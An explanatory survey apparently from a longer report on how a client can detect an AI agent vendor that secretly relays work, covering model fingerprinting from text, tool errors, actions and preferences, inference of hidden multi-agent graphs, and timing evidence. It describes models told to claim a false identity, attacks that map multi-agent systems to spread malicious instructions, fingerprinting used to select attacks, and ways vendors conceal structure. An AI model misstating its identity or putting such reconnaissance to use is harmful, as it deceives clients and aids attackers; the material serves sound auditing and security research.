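Researchers used writing style to detect hidden delegation before AI agents were common. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's, and also recorded keystrokes, which can reveal that a worker pasted text instead of typing it. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A client of an AI agent can't use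 the same method, because the client doesn't see keystrokes and already expects the text to be machine-written. The client needs a detector that tells one model from another, and such detectors have become accurate when the models differ enough. Cai and colleagues cite a 2025 classifier by Sun and colleagues that was about 98% accurate across different models and about 80% accurate between larger and smaller models of one series. But when Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to distinguish four models from their own quantised versions, using 10,000 training samples for each version, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance.

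A simpler test is to ask the agent what model it is, but the answer is imprecise and easy to change. When Cai and colleagues asked each model 500 times, the answers gave only a family name and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. The models correctly answered direct questions about their number of parameters or level of quantisation less than 5% of the time. Identification by name became much less accurate when the researchers instructed three other models to say that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, although some models occasionally contradicted the instruction.

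A vendor may have an honest reason to give such an instruction, because it wants the agent to use the product's name. If the contract-review agent says that a rival company made it, this might be a slip that reveals relaying, or the vendor's own model might have picked up the rival's name by training on answers from the rival's model. The manufacturer should follow up on such a claim, but it proves little by itself. The factual fingerprint is harder to disguise with an instruction. Fang and colleagues told 15 models that they were Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them kept answering the obscure questions in their own way.

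### Quantisation, mixed serving and limited output

Cai and colleagues compared the methods available in early 2025 under conditions that favour a dishonest provider. Quantised models were the hardest to detect. For smaller models, the MMD test usually caught 8-bit substitution in fewer than 20% of trials, and often in close to 5%, even when every answer came from the substitute. These results are hard to reconcile with the high detection rates that Gao and colleagues report for 8-bit models. Cai and colleagues calculated significance by shuffling the answers, which can reduce the test's power somewhat, but Gao and colleagues found similar trends when they did the same. The MMD test also did poorly against 8-bit models in the uniformity-test experiments, which supports Cai and colleagues' findings, although those experiments used fewer answers.

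Benchmark scores are no better for identifying a model. On a widely used test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantised version scored 77.8%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the quantised version scored higher, at 33.2% compared with 29.6%.

Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting flagged none of nine quantised services. This is a weakness if the client cares about precision, because quantising a model can lower its quality and a client who paid for the full version has a legitimate complaint. But quantisation is not evidence of sub-delegation, since a vendor can quantise its own model in-house. If the client only wants to know which model is answering, the test's insensitivity to quantisation is a strength.

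In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the MMD test missed a 20% mixture, but the substitute was just a quantised version of the advertised model. A different model is easier to detect. Fang and colleagues simulated mixtures with different models by replaying stored answers. With two rounds of questions, they could catch 95% of cases only if the substitute handled at least 15% to 34% of requests when it was a budget model, or 22% to 55% when it was in the same class as the advertised model. A vendor that relayed one contract in fifty, or 2%, would be well below these levels.

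Cai and colleagues regard log-probabilities, which give the probability a model assigns to each token, as the strongest software evidence available. However, the values shift slightly when the same model runs on different hardware or software, and providers can withhold or withdraw them. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers they surveyed returned no log-probabilities, and the others returned them for at most 20 tokens at each position. Several providers removed or restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct hidden information about their models. Turning off randomness and looking for identical text doesn't work either, since in 100 queries no commercial service exactly matched the answers of a local copy.

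The manufacturer has less information still. Its agent returns a list of clauses and a redraft, with no log-probabilities and no temperature setting.

### When there is no reference endpoint

Each of the four main tests starts from a trusted source of the claimed model's answers:

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from the claimed model under the same settings |
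| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy of the claimed model's weights |
| Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting | The developer's own endpoint, or an equivalent |
| Single-token fingerprints | A trusted deployment with reasoning switched off |

A flag from any of these tests supports the first claim, that the service differs from what the vendor declared. Fang and colleagues warn that a flag from their test does not prove what the provider intended or which model is answering.

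To test the second claim, that a particular model produced the output, the client can compare the vendor agent with that model. If the manufacturer suspects that the vendor relays requests to a certain rival, it can check whether the vendor agent's answers match those from the rival's public endpoint. In a comparison of four models by Fang and colleagues, a model reproduced its own stored answers to boundary questions 84% to 93% of the time, and other models reproduced them 44% to 79% of the time. If the vendor agent matched 90% of the rival's answers, including its unusual mistakes, the best explanation would be that it was using the rival's model or a closely related one.

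This requires guessing the right rival. The client could instead compare the agent with a library of known models and pick the nearest. But in an open-set test, where the true source may be a model the tester has never sampled, the nearest entry can be wrong. Bruckner used each model's nearest neighbour to identify only its family, and was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

None of these tests addresses the third or fourth claim, and even the first is hard to test for a proprietary agent with no reference endpoint. Gao and colleagues point out that a service's own earlier answers can serve as the reference. The manufacturer could therefore save the agent's answers from its trial, send the same sample contracts again every few months, and test whether the answers have changed. This test would also flag a legitimate upgrade, and it would miss a vendor that had been relaying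 since the first day of the trial.

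## Tests that identify an agent from its actions and errors

Much of what an agent's model writes goes to software rather than to the client. When the contract-review agent needs a file, its model writes a *tool call*, a short message that names a tool and gives its arguments, usually in a strict format called JSON. The harness checks the message with a program called a parser, runs the tool, and returns the result or an error message to the model. The model then produces its next action.

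A vendor's instructions can change the wording of every answer, and some commercial services return only the tool call and no text when a model uses a tool. Instructions about tone and product names probably have less effect on which tool the model picks, how it copies an awkward string into an argument, or whether it checks its work. Several tests published in 2026 look in these habits for a fingerprint, a repeatable pattern that tends to distinguish one model or agent from others.

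### Errors and repairs

Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found that models tend to miscopy strings that their tokenizers cut in unusual places. A human reader might miss the resulting stray space or line break, but a strict parser rejects it.

To find suitable strings, they compare the points at which two tokenizers cut the same text:

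distance = 1 − (cutting points in common) / (cutting points used by either tokenizer).

If one tokenizer cuts a string after its third, fourth and seventh characters, and another cuts it after the second, fourth and seventh, they share two of the four distinct cut points, so the distance is 0.5. The search favours strings with large distances and keeps only those that the claimed model usually copies correctly and the possible substitutes often miscopy.

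Each string produces a *trace*, a list of steps (a₁, o₁), …, (a_L, o_L). Here a_t is the argument that the model writes for the tool at step t, and o_t is the outcome. The outcome consists of a status (success or error) and the exception type, the software's name for what went wrong. The trace leaves out the model's private reasoning.

One test string is an identifier that looks like "ID-892" but has an invisible character after the hyphen. The tester tells the agent to call a tool with exactly this value. GPT-4o usually copies it correctly and the call succeeds. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 often insert a raw line break after the invisible character, which JSON does not allow, so the parser returns a "JSONDecodeError". The smaller model then often shortens the identifier, gets a "ValidationError" because the value no longer fits the tool's rules, and keeps retrying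 without success. The larger model more often escapes the line break. The parser accepts this, but the identifier still contains the added line break.

Zhao and colleagues run each candidate model on a separate set of strings to learn how often it starts with each outcome and how often one kind of repair follows another. The probability of a new trace under model M is then

P(first outcome | M) × P(first repair | first outcome, M) × P(second repair | first repair, first outcome, M) × …

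Suppose that after a JSON error the smaller Llama shortens the argument 70% of the time and the larger one 20%. If the agent shortens it, the odds in favour of the smaller model increase by a factor of 3.5. For each candidate, the test adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the strings, with an adjustment so that long series of retries don't dominate. It then selects the candidate with the highest total.

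The experiment's six candidates were GPT-4o, the two Llama models, two Qwen 2.5 models and a Mistral model. All six ran in the same harness, and the researchers told the five substitutes to claim to be GPT-4o. Random guessing would identify the right model 17% of the time.

| Evidence used, with 50 test strings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Writing style | 29.6% |
| First outcome only | 66.8% |
| Repairs counted without regard to order | 77.0% |
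| First outcome and repairs in order | 96.0% |

The test reached 92.8% accuracy with ten strings and 65.2% with one. The first outcome could not distinguish between the two Llama models or between the two Qwen models, because each pair shares a tokenizer. Adding the repairs raised accuracy to 93% for the Llama pair and 97% for the Qwen pair. The test attributed 2% of the genuine GPT-4o trials to another model and almost never identified a substitute as GPT-4o.

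Accuracy stayed above 94% under three sets of instructions, including one that told the model to deny its identity and one that told it to write clean JSON. It also held up when the researchers raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.8. However, every 50-string trial used the same strings, so the hundred trials per model mainly show that each model behaves consistently on those strings. Zhao and colleagues say the strings may not work on models they haven't tested. All six candidates date from 2024, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. A vendor that doesn't know about the test can also weaken it by using ordinary software that strips invisible characters or puts every tool call into a standard form.

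### How the agent goes about a task

An agent that makes no errors still has to decide what to read, what to change and when to stop. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, built a test called LIDAR from such decisions. It is for developers who run a coding agent on their own computers but rent the model from a remote service. The agent does three small jobs, each in two versions:

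- It fixes a function that mishandles blank text. In one version, the instructions also tell it to run the tests before finishing.
- It runs some tests, fixes a function and confirms that the tests pass. In one version, the first test run fails with a temporary error.
- It changes how a program tidies usernames, without editing the tests. In one version, an outdated test contradicts the instructions.

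LIDAR converts the six runs into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent tests its last edit and whether it investigates a failure before retrying. It then compares them with 15 earlier repetitions for each known model, allowing for how much a model normally varies between repetitions. In one round of the first job, the models differed in ways that a client who saw only the corrected code might not have noticed. DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it, and MiniMax M3 looked up where else the program used the function and ran the tests.

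LIDAR identified the correct model from among 24, drawn from eight families, 91.4% of the time in the harness OpenCode, 98.9% in OpenHands and 96.3% in mini-swe-agent. Model Equality Testing, adapted to choose from the same 24 models, was correct 77.1%, 81.3% and 66.7% of the time. The job with the contradictory test was the most informative, and removing it cut LIDAR's average accuracy in OpenCode and OpenHands from 95.1% to 88.2%. In a trial with six models, instructions to hide the model's identity lowered accuracy by at most 5.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues did not test a substitute trained to imitate another model's habits.

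They also state that behavioural evidence neither shows that two models have the same weights nor authenticates the complete remote path, including any intermediaries between the developer and the model. If LIDAR identifies Kimi K3, that supports the claim that Kimi K3 produced the output, but the model could be running on the advertised company's machines or behind two undisclosed resellers.

Websites can collect similar evidence from agents that visit them. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) put a script on web pages to record clicks, scrolls, key presses and the time between them. Fourteen models answered questions using Wikipedia and chose products on Amazon, and the researchers trained a classifier to tell the models apart. Its average F1 score across the models was between 72.6% and 79.4% on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing.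 A model's F1 score combines the share of its sessions that the classifier recognises with the share of the classifier's attributions to that model that are correct.

Timing was the most useful evidence. Random delays between actions sharply reduced the scores, but a classifier retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of the loss by relying more on features such as where the agent clicked. Changing the harness lowered the scores more than the delays did. A classifier trained on one harness performed almost at chance on the other, although training on both brought the average F1 back to between 74% and 81%. LIDAR also uses separate references for each harness. The harness therefore affects an agent's actions as well as its text, and a client who doesn't know which harness the vendor uses has no suitable references for either test.

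### Choosing between equivalent options

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines only which tool a model picks when several would do the job. For example, a request to send an email might come with tools for Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The researchers use 20 such situations, shuffle the order of the tools, make their descriptions similar in length, and ask 50 times in each. The 1,000 queries cost less than a dollar at typical prices.

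They compare the choices with those from a reference endpoint, using the exact-match form of the maximum mean discrepancy.

AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 small open-weight models and raised no false alarms when comparing each model with itself. In a trial with 12 models, it worked equally well after the researchers replaced the tool names with random strings, so it does not depend on a model's tendency to choose familiar brands.

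AgentProv's main advantage over text tests is that it tolerates hidden instructions. When the researchers added three system prompts to each of five models, AgentProv wrongly reported a substitution in one of the 15 cases (7%), compared with ten (67%) for Model Equality Testing and eight (53%) for the rank-based uniformity test. One false alarm in 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%. That false alarm came from the longest prompt, which had only about 50 tokens, while a contract-review vendor's instructions could run to several pages.

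The researchers then tested nine live endpoints on OpenRouter. AgentProv accepted seven of them, the uniformity test accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted one. Token counts suggested that five endpoints were adding hidden instructions, and AgentProv accepted four of those. This fits the theory that the text tests were reacting to the instructions, but the researchers did not know which model any endpoint was actually running, so some of AgentProv's seven acceptances could be missed substitutions. The researchers also warn that a rejection is "not proof of model substitution", because a provider's settings can also affect tool choice.

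AgentProv can miss partial substitution. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o on some requests, the test missed the substitution once GPT-4o handled half of them. With GPT-5.4-mini replacing GPT-5.4, the test failed once GPT-5.4 handled 40%. A vendor that relayed one request in fifty would almost certainly pass.

An agent's choices can identify its model even if the tester cannot give it any tools. In *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026), an online service asks a visiting agent multiple-choice questions in place of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Yan and colleagues present this mainly as a security risk, since a malicious service could identify the model and then choose an attack that works on it.

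The questions ask for preferences because capable models tend to give the same answers to factual questions. When asked which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, four models each chose the lion in all 20 trials. When asked just to choose an African animal, GPT-5.6-Luna always chose the giraffe and Kimi K2.6 always chose the lion, while Claude Sonnet 5 chose the elephant 18 times and Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the zebra 17 times. The answers to ten questions were enough to identify a model from among 25 with 99.0% accuracy. When asked directly which model they were, the models gave their exact identity in only 8% of replies.

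Yan and colleagues also tried the questions on four agents (OpenClaw, Hermes, Cline and DeepSeek Harness), each with seven different models. Accuracy in identifying the model was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with thirty. The lowest accuracy with ten answers was 67.1%, for Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw. OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, which may have changed the model's choices. The same references worked for all four agents, so a client may not need to know the vendor's harness, although the test only had to distinguish between seven models.

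### Recognising the same agent twice

If the manufacturer suspects that the vendor relays its contracts to a particular rival, identifying the underlying model may not help much, because both companies could legitimately use the same one. The manufacturer would learn more from evidence that the two services share both a model and a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model.

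*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tests whether an agent's base model and system prompt can be identified from ordinary conversation. A classifier using style and word patterns from a few turns was 98% accurate at identifying which of six base models produced them. System prompts were harder to identify. The classifier averaged 91.4% when choosing between two known prompts, but the researchers struggled to get above 63% with a longer list. It could tell a prompt from a short summary of it nearly 99% of the time, and from a paraphrase less than 80% of the time.

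These classifiers need about a thousand sample conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which a client could not collect for a prompt it has never seen. White and colleagues therefore trained a second system to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random matching pair above a random non-matching pair, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For prompts the system had never seen, the AUC was 0.77 with one conversation from each agent and 0.94 with fifty. At one threshold, with fifty conversations, it recognised 76% of matches and wrongly matched 7% of pairs from different agents. With one conversation, it recognised 37% and wrongly matched about 10%.

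The system also worked on deployed services. For five airlines' assistants, with names and flight details disguised, the AUC was between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on how much text the researchers combined. For conversations with suspected scammers, it was 0.81 after the researchers removed messages that the scammers had repeated. In a controlled trial, the AUC fell by 0.10 when another model paraphrased every reply, but using ten pairs of conversations brought it back to 0.94.

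The manufacturer could hold similar conversations with the vendor agent and the rival's public agent, if both agents respond to general conversation. A strong match between their replies would be better evidence of relaying than finding that they share a model, but it would not show who is relaying to whom. The rival might be relaying to the vendor, or both might be reselling a third company's agent.

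### Models the tester has never sampled

Most of the accuracy figures for naming a model come from closed-set tests, in which the true model is always one of the candidates. A classifier that does well in these tests can do poorly in open-set tests, in which it must also detect sessions from models it was not trained on. Lugoloobi and colleagues found Seed-2.0-Lite, a ByteDance model, the easiest to recognise, with an F1 of 96.1% on one set of Wikipedia questions. They then left each model out of the training data in turn and checked whether the classifier would flag its sessions as unfamiliar. For Seed-2.0-Lite, the AUC was 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 on three of the four sets of tasks, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The highest AUC was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set.

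An AUC below 0.5 means that the classifier tended to score Seed-2.0-Lite as more familiar than the models it was trained on. One plausible explanation is that a classifier learns only the differences that separate the models in its training data. If Seed-2.0-Lite has a habit that none of those models share, nothing in the training data would teach the classifier to detect it.

LIDAR and CAPTA did better, but with both, reducing one type of error increases the other. Wang and colleagues gave LIDAR 16 known models, used four others to develop a detector for unknown models, and kept four more unknown models for the final test. Depending on the harness, LIDAR correctly named 71% to 76% of the samples from known models and gave a known model's name to 12% to 15% of the samples from unknown ones. A stricter setting reduced the second rate to 2.5%, but it also reduced the first to 59%. The four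 unknown models in the final test all came from families represented among the 16 known models, so the experiment doesn't show how LIDAR would handle a model from a new family.

With 20 known models and five unknown ones, CAPTA's results after 30 questions depended on how readily it rejected an answer pattern as unfamiliar:

| Share of known models it was set to reject | Unknown models detected | Known models correctly named |
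|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 89.8% |

With five models in the library and 20 outside it, detection at the 1% setting rose to 95.5%. Detection was lower with larger libraries, probably because an unfamiliar model is more likely to resemble a model in the library.

These errors could harm an honest vendor. If the contract-review vendor trained its own private model, no library contains that model, and the correct answer is "unknown". If the test instead returns a rival's name, the manufacturer may accuse the vendor of relaying. A vendor that adapted an open-weight model is also at risk. In the AgentProv experiments, the Hermes models, which another developer made by further training Llama and Mistral models, stayed closer to their original models than to one another. An adapted model could therefore match the original for a legitimate reason.

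### What the manufacturer would need to see

The tests assume very different kinds of access:

| Test | What the tester must see or control | What the manufacturer would need |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrace | Tool arguments, parser errors and retries, in a fixed harness | The vendor's internal record of tool calls |
| LIDAR | The whole run, in a harness on the tester's own machine | The agent's model running in the manufacturer's harness |
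| AgentProv | Returned tool calls, with tools the tester defines, and a reference endpoint | A service that accepts its tools and returns the calls, plus a trusted copy of the claimed model |
| CAPTA | Answers submitted to a service that the tester runs | An agent that collects contracts from the manufacturer's server |
| Browser actions (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | Activity on a page that the tester runs, with training data from the same harness | An agent that works inside the manufacturer's website |
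| Conversation matching (White and colleagues) | The text of conversations | An agent that answers general questions |

For a hosted agent, the manufacturer's best option is probably to keep the contracts on its own site and have the agent retrieve them there. The manufacturer can then ask CAPTA-style questions or record the agent's clicks. It would still miss most of the errors that AgentTrace relies on, because the vendor's parser rejects a malformed tool call before any request leaves the vendor.

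Even so, the manufacturer would be identifying only the model that visits its site. If the vendor's own model downloads a contract and the vendor then sends the text to a rival for review, every click and answer comes from the vendor's model. The test would correctly identify who collected the contract but not who reviewed it.

### When the fingerprint changes during a task

Suppose the agent does all its work on the manufacturer's site and behaves like one model while reviewing eighty supplier contracts but like another when it reaches the staff contracts. The manufacturer might conclude that the vendor has handed the employment-law work to a specialist firm.

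But the vendor could be running both models itself, perhaps a cheap one for routine contracts and a stronger one for difficult ones. The change would then support the first claim if the vendor had promised a single model, and the second if the new pattern matched a known model. It would not support the third claim, that work left the vendor's organisation.

The same model can behave differently on different work, so the model may not have changed. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier recognised Qwen3.5-27B on one set of Wikipedia questions with an F1 of 97.4% when it had trained on questions from that set, but only 1.9% when it had trained on the other set of Wikipedia questions. Moving from supplier contracts to staff contracts could plausibly have a similar effect. Fingerprints can also fade as a task goes on. In a trial by White and colleagues with 24-turn conversations, the AUC for matching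 fell from 0.87 in the first six turns to 0.77 later.

Short hand-offs are even harder to identify. In the browser experiments, the average F1 was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after fifty and 72% after a hundred. A sub-delegate that makes only a dozen clicks leaves too little evidence to identify its model confidently.

None of these six studies tests a hand-off between organisations or tries to find the point in a task where one model takes over from another. Wang and colleagues used one model for each LIDAR fingerprint and left switches within a task to future work. The AgentProv mixed-model experiment changed models between separate requests.

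A direct experiment could run the same long job in three ways: with one model throughout, with a switch to a second model in the same company, and with a switch to that second model at another company. Comparing the first two runs would show how well fingerprinting detects a change of model. If the second model ran in the same harness at both companies, its choices and errors would not depend on which company owned the machines. If the vendor handed the work to a company using the same model and harness as its own, the fingerprint might not change.

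## Inferring several agents behind one interface

The contract-review service might consist of three agents that all run on the same model in the same harness. A fingerprint test would probably identify that one model correctly but would not show that three agents had shared the work. To discover that, the client needs signs that one agent's output became another agent's input.

### Agents and links

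Researchers usually describe such a system as a graph. Each agent is a node, and an arrow from one agent to another means that the second receives the first's output. *CIA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the arrows never form a loop and that a final agent writes the answer the client sees.

Suppose the vendor has a finder that lists risky clauses, a law checker that compares them with employment law, and a redrafter that writes the reply. If they work in that order and all contribute to the reply, three graphs are possible:

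- The finder sends its list to the law checker, which sends its comments to the redrafter.
- The finder and the law checker work separately, and both send their results to the redrafter.
- The finder sends its list to both of the others, and the law checker also sends its comments to the redrafter.

In all three cases, the manufacturer sees only the contract it sent and the redrafter's reply.

### How accurately researchers have recovered the graph

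Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment, in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*. Their paper describes an attack that begins by mapping the agents in a multi-agent system, then spreads malicious instructions through it. They built chain, tree, star, ring and mesh networks using three open-source frameworks (Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL), with GPT-4o behind every agent. They then questioned each network through its public interface to infer its graph, and compared the result with the real graph.

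They score agents and links separately. Node F1 is

2 × (agents correctly identified) / (real agents + inferred agents),

and edge F1 is the same calculation for links, where a link counts only if both its ends and its direction are right. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

combined score = 2 × (node F1 × edge F1) / (node F1 + edge F1).

Suppose the contract-review service is a chain from finder to law checker to redrafter, and the tester wrongly infers a proofreader between the last two. The tester has found all three real agents and invented one, so node F1 is 2 × 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.86. The invented agent lowers edge F1 much more, because it replaces one of the two real links with two false ones. Only one of the three inferred links is correct, so edge F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.40. The combined score is 0.55.

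Liang and colleagues' combined scores, averaged over five runs, were:

| Shape | Magentic-One | LangManus | OWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Ring | 0.969 | 0.985 | 0.938 |
| Mesh | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.938 |
| Tree | 0.926 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| Star | 0.897 | 0.912 | 0.910 |

Every score is above 0.89, and the average is 0.941. (OWL's node, edge and combined scores are the same for the ring and the mesh, which may be a copying error.) Chains were the easiest to recover. Liang and colleagues suggest that branches in trees and stars make it harder to tell which agents are linked.

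These scores are high, but they depend heavily on agents describing themselves honestly. Many of the questions ask agents about their roles and which agents they work with. A vendor can instruct its agents to answer these differently, just as it can instruct a model to give a false name. The scoring may also be somewhat generous, because a language model standardised the agents' names before the researchers compared them.

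### Telling one agent from several

Every system in that accuracy test contained several agents, so the test provides no false-positive rate for detecting whether a system has more than one agent, which is the first thing the manufacturer would ask.

A single model might well describe colleagues that don't exist, especially if the question implies that it has some. To reduce hallucinations, Liang and colleagues combine several rounds of answers and keep the majority answer when they conflict. This removes inventions that vary from round to round, but not an imaginary team that the model describes the same way each time. They also let a language model fill obvious gaps in the graph, which could make an imaginary team look more complete.

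A useful control would be to put the same questions to single agents with realistic contract-review instructions and count how often they report a team. Until somebody does this, a reply that mentions a "compliance specialist" is weak evidence that one exists. Response times might be a separate clue, since passing work between agents usually takes time.

### What the final answer has to repeat

An ordinary client can learn about an intermediate agent in this way only if something from that agent survives into the final answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, express this as a product of three probabilities:

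P(success) = P(the question reaches the agent) × P(the agent reveals the information) × P(the information survives to the final answer).

If each probability is 0.9, the client succeeds 73% of the time. If the redrafter passes on only a list of clauses and a new draft, the last probability is close to 0 and the client almost never succeeds, however much the law checker reveals. Wang and colleagues observe that existing applications often keep each agent's information strictly separate from the final output. They still report recovering the architecture with 92% success in most cases, in tests on 810 synthetic applications.

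Wu and colleagues rely less on agents' descriptions of their neighbours. They get the system to repeat the intermediate agents' work in its final answer, then compare the content to find links between agents. If the law checker's comments closely follow the finder's list, the finder probably sent the checker that list. In their experiments, they recovered between 87% and 96% of the agents' outputs.

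Two agents can write similar things without communicating, because they use the same model or are reviewing the same contract. When Wu and colleagues did not correct for this, their method's AUC for telling linked from unlinked pairs of agents was between 0.51 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. After they separated out what all the agents' outputs had in common and trained the method on links suggested by GPT-5, the average AUC rose to 0.87.

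Some of that success may be due to how densely connected the networks were. The method had its highest AUC, 0.99, on networks with an average of 3.07 agents and 3.14 links. Three agents in a fixed order can have at most three links, so nearly every possible link was present. A tester who knew the order and drew every possible link would have been right about nearly all of them, while the method's accuracy was 90%. The method is more informative for sparser networks. In one set with seven agents and about nine of 21 possible links, drawing every link would have added about 12 false ones. The method reached an accuracy of 81% and an AUC of 0.83 on that set.

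A graph recovered with special questions may also differ from the one used for ordinary work. Wu and colleagues built their networks with tools that fit the connections to the task. A vendor with a similar system might use one set of agents for the manufacturer's test question and another for a staff contract. Questions meant to reach as many agents as possible could also bring in agents that normal contracts never reach.

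### What each tester could see

Published accounts disagree about how much access these methods need. *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the tester has already obtained the messages passed between agents, perhaps through a memory leak. It cites the three studies by Liang, Wu, Wang and their colleagues as precedent. But in all three, the tester can only send requests and read the final answer, and so sees intermediate material only when that answer repeats it.

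The two assumptions are nearly equivalent when the final answer repeats almost everything, but very different when the service returns a short, fixed report, as the contract-review agent may. Cheung and colleagues' accuracy figures therefore apply to a tester with much better access than the manufacturer has.

*WebWeaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the tester controls one agent inside the system, knows which agents take part, and has collected similar conversations on which to train a classifier. The classifier identifies which agent sent each incoming message. This method could suit a research project in which several universities each contribute an agent. It is a poor way to discover a secret sub-delegate, because the tester must already have a list of the participants.

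| Study | What the tester can see or control | Whether the manufacturer has this access |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Its own requests and the final answers | Yes, but the answers must repeat intermediate material |
| Wu and colleagues | Its own requests and the final answers | Yes, with the same condition |
| Wang and colleagues | Its own requests, the final answers and the system's general purpose | Yes, with the same condition |
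| Xiong and colleagues | One agent inside the system, the list of participants and training conversations | No |
| Cheung and colleagues | The messages between agents | No, unless the vendor shares them or they leak |

Even if the manufacturer has the necessary access, it may not be allowed to use it this way. These papers treat the graph as the vendor's intellectual property and the inference as an attack. A client that wants to try such a test should first check its contract or ask the vendor for permission.

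### When the vendor hides the structure

Two studies report ways to conceal the graph while largely preserving the quality of the system's answers. In Cheung and colleagues' study, concealment reduced the edge F1 of Wu and colleagues' method from over 0.87 to 0.62. In *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection*, by He, Wen and colleagues (2026), the method's AUC was 0.64 to 0.68 with concealment, compared with the 0.76 to 0.86 that Wu and colleagues had reported for the same type of network without it.

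The method still did better than chance, so the concealment was incomplete. But a client could easily mistake a misleading graph for an accurate one, so an inferred graph with no suspicious agent is not a good reason to clear a vendor. Concealment is not a sign of guilt either, since an honest vendor may want to stop competitors from copying its design.

### Why the graph does not show who owns each agent

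Suppose the manufacturer obtains a perfect graph of the finder, law checker and redrafter. If the vendor runs the redrafter, each of the other two agents could belong to the vendor or to another company. Three of the four possible arrangements involve an outside company, but the graph is the same in all four. The client's whole record could also be the same, for the reason given in the argument about in-house copies.

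The definitions used in this research leave out who owns each agent. Wu and colleagues define a system by its graph and a profile of each agent's instructions, tools and other settings. Xiong and colleagues discuss systems whose agents belong to different institutions, but their method infers which agents communicate with each other, not which institution runs each one.

Work can also leave the vendor without adding a node to the graph. If the finder sends a contract to an outside translation tool, that tool is part of the finder's profile, as is the model behind the finder. Liang and colleagues ran their frameworks on a local server, but their agents used GPT-4o, a closed model, so text from every agent must have gone to an outside service. Even a perfect graph of their agents would not include that service. The number of agents therefore doesn't show whether contracts leave the vendor,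 since one agent could send them all outside and ten could keep them all in-house.

A correct graph can still support the first claim, that the service differs from what the vendor declared, if the vendor promised that a single agent would do the work. The manufacturer can also use the graph to decide what to examine next. For example, if the final answer repeats the law checker's comments word for word, the manufacturer can fingerprint those comments separately from the redrafter's prose. A match with a closed model would then point to an outside service.

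Linking the law checker to a particular company takes more evidence. If the law checker gives a company's name, the name could be invented or come from instructions the vendor wrote. A close match between the law checker and that company's public agent would be better evidence, but it would not show who supplies whom. The vendor's supplier list, invoices and access records could show that it had an account with the company, but not that it used the account for the manufacturer's work. The strongest evidence would be a record on the company's own servers showing that text from the manufacturer's contract arrived through the vendor's account while the vendor agent was working on the contract.

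## Evidence from response times, token counts and prices

If the contract-review agent passes a contract to another company, the text has to travel there and back, and the other company will normally charge for the work. The manufacturer can time the replies itself and read its invoices, so it might notice the extra delay or cost, but many other things affect both.

### Where the time goes

The time between sending a contract and receiving the end of the review is a sum:

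response time = network travel + queueing + reading the input + hidden reasoning + tool calls + generation + extra hop.

Queueing is the wait for a free processor. Hidden reasoning is text that a model writes before answering and the provider doesn't show. The extra hop is the additional trip between the vendor and a sub-delegate. The times below are invented but plausible for one long contract.

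| Part | Time | Innocent reasons for it to change |
|---|---|---|
| Network travel between client and vendor | 0.1 s | A different route or a congested connection |
| Queueing | 0.5 s | Other customers' requests |
| Reading the input | 1 s | The contract's length |
| Hidden reasoning | 12 s | A harder contract or a different setting |
| Tool calls | 3 s | A slow database |
| Generation (800 tokens at 20 ms each) | 16 s | A longer answer or different hardware |
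| Extra hop | 0.06 s | A security filter or gateway on the way |

The hop accounts for about 0.2% of the total. Relaying also replaces the vendor's own queueing, reasoning and generation with the sub-delegate's. If the sub-delegate has faster hardware, this could easily save more time than the hop adds, so a relayed review may arrive sooner than one the vendor produces itself.

### Time to first token and the gaps between tokens

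Many services stream their answers, sending text as the model writes it. The client can then measure the gaps between tokens and the *time to first token*, which includes everything that happens before the answer starts. It measures these from the arrival times of network packets, each of which may hold several tokens.

An intermediary can change both measurements. Suppose a model produces its first token after one second and another 499 at intervals of 20 ms, and that relaying adds 60 ms:

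| Arrangement | First text arrives | Gap between pieces | Last text arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intermediary | 1.00 s | 20 ms | 10.98 s |
| Intermediary forwards each token at once | 1.06 s | 20 ms | 11.04 s |
| Intermediary forwards 25 tokens at a time | 1.54 s | 500 ms | 11.04 s |
| Intermediary waits for the whole answer | 11.04 s | None | 11.04 s |

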